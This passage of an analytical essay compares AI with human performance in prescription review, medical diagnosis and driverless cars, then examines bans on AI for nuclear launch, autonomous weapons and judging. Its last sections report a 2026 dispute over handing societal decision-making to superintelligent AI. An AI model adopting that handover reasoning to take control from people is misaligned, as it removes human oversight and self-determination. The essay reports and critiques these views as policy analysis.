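Airports test whether screeners are paying attention by using software to insert images of guns and bombs into X-rays of ordinary bags and record whether the screeners notice. A clinic could similarly add a few bad prescription renewals to the doctors' queue and block any that they approve. The share they approve is a direct estimate of how often they miss bad renewals. The clinic needs this estimate to judge whether the doctors' approval is an effective safeguard.

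Planted errors should be rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images that resembled baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If half of the renewals in a test were bad, the doctors would therefore look much more vigilant than they are on a normal day.

Rare errors take time to accumulate. If one renewal in 200 contains a planted error, 20 doctors who each review 50 renewals a day would together encounter 60 such errors in 12 working days. If they caught all 60, the clinic could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that they miss no more than 5% of errors like these. If they missed three, the upper limit would be about 12%.

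Planting errors tests only whether doctors catch the kinds of errors someone has thought of. The clinic should plant omissions and plausible wrong values as well as obvious blunders, and add new errors whenever the system fails in a new way. It also needs to repeat the test, since doctors can lose skill and attention.

### How much credit approval deserves

Suppose a renewal system would cause 2,000 harms per million renewals without review, and the regulator's limit is 200. The company says its doctors will prevent 95% of these harms, which would leave 100. If they prevent only 40%, 1,200 would remain, six times the limit. The written procedure and the doctors' signatures could be the same in both cases.

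A test with 60 planted errors would help settle this. If the doctors catch them all, the regulator can assume that at most 5% of harmful failures get through, which meets the limit. If they miss three, a cautious estimate is about 250 harms per million, and the company needs more testing, better review or a better system.

When nobody has tested the reviewers, the safest rule is to give their approval no credit and ask whether the function would be acceptable if the system acted alone. This rule may be too strict in a low-stakes setting, because reviewers probably catch some errors. Doctronic's doctors rejected 9% of the renewals that its system recommended. An organisation in such a setting can start with a cautious guess about how much reviewers catch and correct it as results come in. In a catastrophic setting, the guess could make an unsafe function look safe, as Boeing's untested assumption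 that pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS fault did.

When chemical engineers add up the safeguards at a plant, they commonly assume that an operator's response to an alarm makes an accident at most ten times less likely, unless they have special justification for assuming more. Even that assumption requires that the alarm work independently of whatever caused the problem, and that the operator have clear instructions and enough time. Someone who approves AI outputs has a harder job, because an alarm alerts the operator to a problem, while a bad output can look like all the good ones. A tenfold reduction therefore seems generous for any reviewer who hasn't passed a test.

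## The human baseline and the cost of withholding AI

People who check AI outputs miss many errors, and people who do the work themselves make plenty of their own. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of US state highway-safety offices, complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. His complaint is a short version of what might be called the *replacement argument*:

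1. People perform the function now, and their errors cause harm.
2. The AI system would cause less harm.
3. If regulators permit the system, it will take those people's place.
4. Refusing it therefore allows harm that permission would prevent.
5. So regulators should permit AI as soon as it is better than people.

Few dispute that people make harmful errors. Whether AI would cause less harm depends on which people it is compared with, and whether it would replace them depends on what patients, passengers and employers do. The case for using AI can also fail when a third option is better than either the people or the AI system, such as a person working with AI, or a better system that will be ready in six months.

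### Choosing the baseline

The *baseline* should be whatever would happen to the same cases if nobody used the system. In medicine, that might be care from an average general practitioner, a specialist, or a doctor who uses another AI system, or it might be no care at all.

Imagine a rural clinic whose only doctor can see 60 of every 100 patients. The doctor's mistakes harm 5% of the patients she sees, an AI system would harm 8%, and 30% of patients who get no care come to harm.

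| Who treats the 100 patients | Patients harmed |
|---|---|
| The doctor sees 60 and nobody sees the rest | 15 |
| The doctor sees 60 and the AI system sees the rest | 6.2 |
| The AI system sees everyone | 8 |

Suppose a clinic has an AI system that is worse than its doctor. The clinic should still use the system for patients she can't see. If the clinic then dismissed her to save money, harm would rise again, so a regulator might permit the system only for those patients.

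In the NOHARM tests of medical advice, doing nothing would have been riskier than following even the worst AI system. But the tests used questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and the usual alternative to using AI is to wait for the specialist's answer.

A doctor with AI is not always better than AI alone. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. Those doctors scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for the others, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. But in the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. The value of combining people with AI therefore has to be measured for each function.

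### Microsoft's simulated patients

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, and the journal *Science* published the study behind it. The system runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors, who question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the main results:

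| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference materials | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% correct | 36% | 22% |

On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for doctors. It also spent an estimated third to half as much on tests. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), much of the gain came from the underlying models, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. A hospital running the same panel on a weaker model couldn't expect the same accuracy.

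The doctors were general practitioners and general internists. In a real hospital, specialists or a team would usually handle the very hard cases, and neither took part. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that in the first version of the study, the system was right up to 85% of the time, more than four times as often as the doctors. But PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare* noted that the doctors had worked without colleagues or reference materials. In the 2026 results, letting doctors look things up cut the system's lead from nearly fourfold to 2.3-fold. Nobody has measured how much letting them consult a specialist would reduce it.

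Simulated patients also leave out some of the work of diagnosis. In the first version, a language model held each case record, revealed findings on request, and made up plausible results for tests the real patient never had. A real patient may forget a symptom, refuse a test or get worse while waiting for one. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

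Accuracy doesn't measure how much harm the errors would do, either. At the emergency rates, the system would misdiagnose 200 patients in 1,000 and the doctors 530. The system would still do more harm overall if its average error were more than 2.65 times as harmful as the doctors'. This could happen if doctors who can't name a disease are good at ruling out the most dangerous ones, while the system sometimes misses a heart attack.

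Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The simulated emergency cases came from a database of that hospital's patients, so success there would be only limited evidence about hospitals with different patients and records. The results so far are a very good reason to run the study, but they don't justify replacing emergency doctors.

### How Waymo compares its cars with people

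Waymo has much stronger evidence because its cars have already driven among real people. Through June 2026, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The result depends on how Waymo estimated the human rate. It took police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and kept only passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads. It counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and a fleet's record includes each of its own vehicles. It raised the injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It also gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts tend to have more crashes.

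With an allowance for unreported crashes, the human rate was 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Over the whole distance, that is about 1,023 crashes against 182. The allowance is open to doubt because it comes from a national estimate. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

Other differences are harder to adjust for. The benchmark doesn't account for the time of day. It also leaves out crashes that a Waymo may have helped to cause without touching another vehicle, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either. 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles are driven empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo persuasively replies that crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less frequent, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

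### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). *Rise of the machines* used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. Companies had to report even small scrapes, so the researchers first judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and kept only 22% of 736 reports from all the companies.

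IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own. Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 such crashes instead of 64, so the researchers would have had to exclude nearly 140 Waymo crashes by mistake to erase the difference.

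The gap varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, which Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests may reflect inconsistent police reporting. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so the two groups probably drove on roads with different speed limits.

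The check is also only partly independent, since the mileage came from Waymo. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so we can't calculate their crash rates, and Waymo's record is no evidence that their cars are safe. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that a US insurers' association wants data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before its members price automated miles differently. Still, two analyses with different methods both found that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do.

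### Better than which driver?

The average human driver is a strange standard because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, puts a car that merely matches it "somewhere between drunk and sober". He used a study that recorded more than 3,500 drivers in their own cars:

| Driving | Crashes per 100 million miles |
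|---|---|
| All driving | 2,020 |
| Sober | 2,010 |
| Attentive | 1,350 |
| Sober, rested, attentive and cautious | 1,347 |
| With a child in the back seat | 673 |

Nearly all of the 33% difference between average and model driving comes from differences in attention. Drunk driving hardly affects these figures because it was rare and most of the crashes were minor, but it has a much larger effect on deaths.

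Waymo would probably pass even if the standard were stricter than the average driver. If model drivers also had 33% fewer *injury* crashes than average, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be 73% below theirs. It would be about 47% below that of people driving with a child in the back. These comparisons are rough because Goodall's data include minor collisions that injure nobody.

Which drivers the cars replace matters more when the cars are only slightly safer than the average driver. Suppose nine drivers in ten have one crash per million miles and the tenth has ten, for an average of 1.9. A driverless car with 1.5 crashes per million miles beats the average but is worse than nine drivers in ten. If such cars replace only the worst drivers, the overall rate falls to 1.05. If they replace only the other nine in ten, it rises to 2.35. A robotaxi may replace a sober taxi driver or someone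 who would have driven home from a bar, and we can't tell which from the fleet's crash rate.

The effect of Waymo's service on crashes depends on how much human driving its cars replace, and some rides replace none. Waymo instead considers total driving, which it argues would have to grow by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. On Waymo's figures, its cars can drive about 5.6 miles for each human mile they replace before injury crashes increase. If half of their miles are empty and half of their passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, they drive four miles for each human mile they replace. Injury crashes would then fall by about 29%, rather than the 82% expected if every Waymo mile replaced a human one. Allowing the service would still be worthwhile, but a system with a smaller safety advantage over human drivers could increase injury crashes under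 the same conditions.

### What waiting costs

Waymo estimates that its cars, driving 4 million miles a week, prevent about thirteen injury crashes a week and one serious crash every eight days, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that rate, if a regulator stopped the service for a month and average drivers took over every ride, there would be about 56 more injury crashes.

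Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, made the best-known estimate of what waiting could cost. They compared a policy of selling driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with a policy of waiting until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios:

| | Release when slightly safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
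|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020, 10% safer | 2040, about 90% safer |
| They become about 90% safer | By 2035 | Already so at launch |
| They drive 80% of US miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in most of them it also did so in the short run. RAND stresses that the model doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. Users supply those assumptions and it calculates the deaths. In simplified form, the lives saved in a year are

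deaths expected without the cars × share of miles they drive × fraction by which they are safer.

If 40,000 road deaths are expected in a year and self-driving cars drive 5% of miles, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers save 200 lives that year, while cars that are 90% safer save 1,800. The slightly safer cars save few lives at first. Most of the advantage of deploying them comes from starting adoption earlier and from the assumption that driving on public roads makes the cars improve faster.

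Kalra and Groves considered it implausible that cars could improve quickly without wide deployment, but that assumption looks weaker now. Waymo reached its 82% while driving less than 0.01% of US miles. It did need public roads and paying passengers, and city streets are only part of driving. Still, a regulator could have demanded far more than 10% without waiting until 2040.

Public reaction also affects when driverless cars should be released. Kalra told RAND that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and that the right time for release was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Goodall describes a survey of 499 people in Tianjin, China, whose answers implied that driverless cars would be tolerable only if they were 75–80% safer than human drivers. The survey gave people crash rates about a quarter of the true American ones, so the exact numbers are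 doubtful, but a car only 10% safer than human drivers might well have met resistance.

The model also gives no reason to stop at 10% safer. If early sales made cars improve fast enough, releasing cars that were *more* dangerous than human drivers could save lives by 2070. Most people would object that this sacrifices today's passengers and pedestrians for the benefit of later ones, and counting deaths can't resolve that objection.

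Finally, the comparison depends on the cars being safer at launch, and Kalra acknowledged that nobody had an accepted way to establish this. Waiting can be worthwhile when it reduces such doubts. Suppose a renewal system that handles 10,000 requests a day appears to cause one fewer harm per 10,000 requests than doctors do. A 90-day delay would then result in 90 more harms. But if there is a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would harm 5,000 people, and the extra testing has a 50% chance of finding it, the delay would prevent 250 harms on average. If the flaw would harm only 500 people, the delay would prevent 25 on average, too few to justify waiting.

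### What a better average can hide

Some people worry that AI makes kinds of mistakes that people don't. A reader of alyssavance (2022), *Humans are very reliable agents*, said that everyday jobs have developed around human mistakes. A pharmacist knows which mistakes doctors tend to make, and may not look for an AI system's. Measuring outcomes in real use captures unfamiliar errors along with familiar ones, which largely answers this worry for Waymo's city driving. The mix of injury crashes has changed, with intersection crashes falling by 96% and front-to-rear crashes by only 48%, so front-to-rear crashes now make up about half of Waymo's total. Many of these are probably other drivers running into a Waymo, since IIHS found that its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than people did but were rear-ended only 40% less often. The worry still applies to Microsoft's study, which had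 no real outcomes to measure.

An AI system that reduces average harm can also shift harm to different people. Suppose doctors' renewals harm 5 patients with kidney disease and 100 others each year, while an AI system would harm 20 and 30. The total falls from 105 to 50, but kidney patients face four times the risk. Sending them to doctors and everyone else to the system would reduce the total to 35 without making either group worse off. Regulators should therefore compare harm in each group as well as overall. Waymo's record shows no such shift among the road users it reports separately. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

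Copies of an AI system can also fail together, which people rarely do on the same scale. The system's average failure rate reflects little of this risk if such a failure hasn't happened yet, so a system that fails less often than people do still needs limits on how much damage one shared fault can do.

The lack of accountability is partly a legal problem. After a bad renewal, a clinic might blame the software company, which might blame the model's developer. Legislators can settle who pays by making one company liable in advance. Walker Smith judged in *Automated Driving & Product Liability* that under conservative assumptions the costs would be large, "but not extraordinarily so". If Waymo had to compensate people after every injury crash involving its cars, it would pay for about 182 crashes, compared with the more than a thousand that human drivers would have had. Compensation won't satisfy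 a family that wants a person to answer for a death, but the same would be true of a no-fault compensation scheme for human drivers.

The hardest objection to test is that short tests understate how reliable people are. alyssavance estimated that if American drivers make 100 decisions a mile and have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they make a fatal mistake only once in 10 billion decisions. Another reader replied that few of those 100 decisions are matters of life and death, because drivers can correct most bad decisions with the next one. The reply is right, and safer roads and cars also explain some of the low crash rate. But people often slow down or ask for help when something seems strange, and a test that scores single answers doesn't measure this.

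Such a test can also hide a large difference. If doctors make a dangerous error once in 100,000 renewals and a system does so once in 1,000, the system still has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 test cases without one. It would then look as safe as the doctors, although it makes dangerous errors a hundred times as often. Comparing both over the same long period of real work, as Waymo and IIHS did, solves this problem.

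### Too weak and too strict

Being safer than humans is too weak a standard when a developer could easily prevent some of the remaining harm. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The cars' low injury rate did not justify letting them continue to do so.

Comparison with human performance is also too weak a test when people are doing unusually badly. Britain has less than half as many road deaths per mile as the United States, so an American regulator who asks only whether a car beats local drivers is accepting a poor baseline. The baseline can also get worse. If doctors stop renewing prescriptions and lose practice, an AI system will look better by comparison each year without having improved. A regulator could prevent this by measuring the human error rate before the system takes over and keeping that rate as the standard. For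 a function like shutting a reactor's steam valve, performing slightly better than operators on average isn't enough if the same hidden fault could disable the valve in every plant.

The standard is too strict when nobody else can do the work, as with the patients the rural doctor can't see, or when AI adds a check without replacing anyone. A pharmacist might miss 10% of dangerous drug interactions and a program 30%. If the program checks prescriptions after the pharmacist and their misses are independent, only 3% get past both. Requiring the program to beat the pharmacist first would leave the miss rate at 10%. A clinic using both would still have to keep false alarms from wasting too much of the pharmacist's time.

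Regulators can also be too strict about evidence. Waymo says its cars haven't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. If regulators had insisted on that comparison before allowing driverless service, the cars could never have driven the miles needed for it, and Waymo estimates there would have been about 55 more crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

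## Functions withheld from AI whatever its test scores

Some people think an AI system should not launch nuclear weapons or sentence a criminal, even if it would decide more wisely than any president or judge. They can accept all of Waymo's crash figures and still hold that, for a few functions, doing better than people isn't enough to justify using AI.

### Bans that evidence could lift

A ban may rest on *present unreliability*, meaning that AI isn't good enough at the function yet, or that nobody has shown it is. Such a ban should end once there is good evidence that AI is reliable enough. A ban may also rest on *principle*, in which case a perfect record would make no difference. People often give both kinds of reason at once, so it helps to ask whether they would keep the ban if a system had worked flawlessly for twenty years.

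A dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, involved both kinds. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that greater accuracy wouldn't answer. He objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that today's models aren't reliable enough, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve them. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, notes that Amodei told CBS the same month that such weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy, if adversaries deploy them first.

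The Pentagon replied that it didn't intend to do either, but that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. When Anthropic refused to change its position, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged this in court.

Each side had a reasonable point. A manufacturer often knows best where its product fails, and may refuse to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. But a ban on principle concerns what a country's armed forces may do, and voters can't remove a company's executives. The argument took place in a contract negotiation partly because no American law banned autonomous weapons.

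### The argument from catastrophe

The case for keeping AI away from nuclear launch usually starts from the size of the harm:

1. One wrong decision would cause a catastrophe that nobody could undo.
2. A system should have this power only if someone has shown that it would almost never decide wrongly.
3. Nobody can show this before the system has the power.
4. So nobody should give it the power.

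The third premise is about evidence, so the ban is provisional in theory, but it is close to permanent in practice. There have been no nuclear exchanges to test a system on or to base simulations on, and a real enemy would try to deceive the system in ways the simulations' designers hadn't thought of.

One objection is that the third premise is just as true of people, so if a lack of evidence disqualifies AI, it seems to disqualify presidents too. No president has faced a real nuclear attack. Nobody has launched a nuclear weapon by mistake in the 77 years since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power, but by the rule of three, that record supports only an upper limit of about 4% a year on the chance of a mistaken launch, or one every 26 years.

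As long as nuclear weapons exist, someone has to control them. Some people conclude that nobody should have them, but the practical choice is whether to add a machine that could launch them. The United States would lose little by withholding this function from a safe system, because its missile submarines would probably survive a first strike and a president could wait and still retaliate. If permitting an unsafe system would be a million times as bad as withholding a safe one, the earlier rule for permission would require the country to be 99.9999% sure that the system is safe, and no argument about AI deserves that much confidence.

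This reply is weaker for a country whose weapons might not survive an attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. By most accounts, Perimeter automated much of the process but left the last decision to officers in a bunker. In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States needs an automated system too, because newer weapons leave a president too little time to decide. Their worry is reasonable, but a country can also give its leaders more time by making its forces and communications harder to destroy, without creating a new way to start a war by accident.

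### The argument from accountability

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons would leave nobody responsible for the deaths they caused. His argument, extended to other grave decisions, goes roughly like this:

1. When a decision kills or imprisons someone, a person must be answerable for it. Others must be able to demand that person's reasons, and to blame or punish them if the decision was wrong.
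2. When an AI system decides, its developer couldn't predict the decision and the person who deployed it didn't make it, so it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible.
3. Nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
4. So nobody is answerable, and AI should not make such decisions.

The second premise is the doubtful one. The law often holds people responsible for acts they didn't choose. Employers pay for their employees' negligence, and a commander can be guilty of war crimes she should have prevented her troops from committing. An officer who releases a weapon over a crowded city, knowing it sometimes misidentifies civilians as soldiers, has chosen to take that risk.

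Human decision-makers also escape punishment more often than the argument suggests. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel and brought no criminal charges.

A defender of Sparrow can reply that naming a responsible person isn't enough, because blaming an officer who had no realistic way of foreseeing or stopping the attack is only a formality. This is right, but it supports strict conditions more than a ban. The officer should know how often and when the weapon errs, have the authority to refuse it, and have records that show what happened. If no officer will accept responsibility on those terms, the military has good reason not to use the weapon.

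### The argument from dignity and legitimacy

In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global ban on autonomous weapons. He called them "morally repugnant" and argued that life-and-death decisions must remain exclusively human, as Hale (2026) reported in *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*. The thought behind this is usually something like:

1. To kill or imprison a person rightly, whoever decides must appreciate what that person stands to lose.
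2. A machine can process information about a life but can't appreciate its value.
3. So a machine should not decide, however accurate it is.

The second premise depends on unsettled questions about machine minds. Even if it is true, the argument could require accepting more civilian deaths. If human-aimed weapons would kill 100 civilians in a campaign and autonomous ones would kill 40, someone who insists on human aim has to justify the 60 additional deaths. Most victims of artillery die without the gunner knowing that they exist, so it is hard to see what dignity human aim gives them.

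A better reply is based on *legitimacy*, the right to exercise power over others. On this view, public power is legitimate only if it comes from the people it governs and they can take it back. A government that needs thousands of soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on fellow citizens, as soldiers sometimes do. Autonomous weapons let it use force with the agreement of far fewer people. This danger could grow as the weapons become more reliable, so no accuracy test can rule it out.

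The objection to the legitimacy version is that an elected parliament could vote to give AI these powers. Such a vote would settle the matter only as long as a later parliament could reverse it. The later parliament could not use its right to reverse the decision if nobody still knew how to do the work, or if the people who control the machines refused to give them up.

### What the nuclear texts rule out

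In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Keating attributes the agreement to the belief that people, for all their flaws, should make decisions about the deadliest weapons. The agreement isn't a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's software.

A month later Congress passed its own policy in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, states that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" about nuclear weapons. Congress also named early warning, secure communications and planning as areas where AI could help. Encode, which helped to develop the provision, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as keeping final authorisation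 firmly under human control. That is probably what its supporters wanted, but "should not compromise" is weaker than a prohibition.

Some members of Congress want firmer language. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the next defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. Another Senate bill, S. 4113, would bar the Defense Department from using AI to execute a launch, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*.

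| Text | Legal force | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | None | AI control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, planning, targeting and communications |
| Section 1638, 2024 | A statement of US policy | Compromising the rule that people must act to carry out a president's decision | Early warning, communications and planning, all of which Congress encouraged |
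| Senate committee draft, 2026 | None unless enacted | AI in any decision to start a launch or detonation | Nuclear targeting |
| S. 4113 | None unless enacted | AI executing a launch or detonation | Advice about whether to launch |

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, but the committee left it out of its draft.

The wording matters because deciding and executing are different functions. A law that only bars AI from executing a launch would let a system tell the president to launch, while one that only bars AI from deciding might let software carry out a person's order. A system that assesses the attack, recommends a response and drafts the order would comply with all four texts, as long as a person made and carried out the decision.

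### Autonomous weapons

American policy does not require a person to approve each attack. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that the Arms Control Association notes has never been clearly defined. An officer who chooses the area, the type of target and the hours of operation might satisfy it without seeing any individual target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive systems, such as guns that shoot down missiles heading for a ship, are exempt because they have to fire before a person could react.

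The Senate committee's draft would define the phrase more precisely. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the military would have to record how the weapon selected its targets and log failures and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would regulate autonomous weapons, treating them mainly as a problem of reliability and accountability. Much would depend on the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to show that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

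Congress gave itself more oversight of autonomous weapons for fiscal year 2026, including access to the department's legal analysis, according to the legal publication Lawfare. In October 2026 the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging it to put robust limits into the 2027 act.

Guterres wants to go much further, though his call doesn't bind any state. In 2023 he had proposed a treaty by 2026 that would ban weapons that work without human control and can't comply with the laws of war, and regulate other autonomous weapons. The main practical objection is Amodei's point about adversaries. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs a person's approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software, which an army could change quickly. A treaty would still be useful if it discouraged armies from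 deploying such weapons openly or stopped companies from selling them freely, though it couldn't guarantee that no army had them ready.

### Judges

In guidance issued in December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court told the country's courts that AI must not decide cases in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use its output only as a reference. The same guidance encourages courts to use AI to find similar cases, check evidence and draft documents.

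The preamble to the EU's AI Act allows AI to support judges but reserves the final decision for people. The Act classes systems that help courts interpret facts or apply the law as high-risk, but not software for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments. In the United States, Wisconsin's supreme court ruled in 2016 that judges may consider a commercial risk score at sentencing but may not let it determine the sentence.

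There is good evidence that judges do some of this work badly. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City records to compare judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions of who would miss court. They estimated that the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 42% without more missed dates. Even gains half that size would mean that many people were jailed because a judge overestimated their risk of missing court.

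Bail suits this comparison because the law requires judges to make a prediction, and later events show whether it was right. Most judicial decisions can't be checked this way. When a judge decides what "reasonable care" required or how many years in prison a robbery deserves, no later event shows whether the answer was correct. An examiner could only compare the system's decisions with those of judges, and a high score would show that it imitates them well. Imitation might produce good judgments, but it wouldn't give the system a right to make them. The argument from legitimacy is therefore stronger here than for a narrow task like reading mammograms.

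Accountability is a weaker reason to require human judges than it first appears. American judges generally can't be sued over their rulings. They answer for them by giving reasons that a higher court can examine, and an AI system can do the same. Consent can also supply some of the legitimacy that an AI judge lacks. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The parties must choose to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews its decisions. It seems reasonable to let two companies settle a billing dispute this way. A defendant facing prison hasn't agreed to the process, so the state should have to provide a human judge.

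### The November 2026 dispute

On 25 November 2026, Mills reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decision-making power to *superintelligent* AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Her sources described a consensus among some employees that this will happen and, in many cases, should. They extend the argument for driverless cars, reasoning that once AI prevents disasters better than any person, it becomes irrational or even unethical for people to keep control.

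Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete specific tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. Amodei also wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by it.

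Two of Amodei's rivals had also opposed handing control to AI earlier in the month. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that if curing cancer requires losing all agency and control over the future, AI has "a terrible sales pitch". Castro (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman had also called a gradual handover "a terrible idea", as Amodei did.

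The three men's stated positions on whether AI should govern are therefore nearly identical. The harder cases lie between governing and completing a task. Amodei told *The New York Times* in February that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. That could mean braking a car, which few people would call governing, or deciding which patients get scarce organs, which is much closer to it. In a 2024 essay he imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. Distributing resources is a large part of what governments do. Mills also quotes him as saying that there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even where people make worse decisions than AI would, which amounts to accepting some bans on principle.

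Critics doubted the reassurances for different reasons. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees about Amodei, because he thinks the denial matches Amodei's earlier public statements. But in *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the companies reject a handover without having a better plan, and he knows of no good alternative except not building superintelligent AI. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that a democratic process would start with whether to build such AI at all. This applies the legitimacy argument to an earlier decision than the ones the executives were discussing.

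Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, thinks there is a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will take over from people. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his view that people accept this because they think it's inevitable, whether or not they think it's good. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who said a handover wasn't the outcome he preferred, but he saw no other option. Nuclear launch is a modest counterexample, because governments could have automated it decades ago but, as far as outsiders know, still require a person to make the decision.

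### When AI prepares everything before the decision

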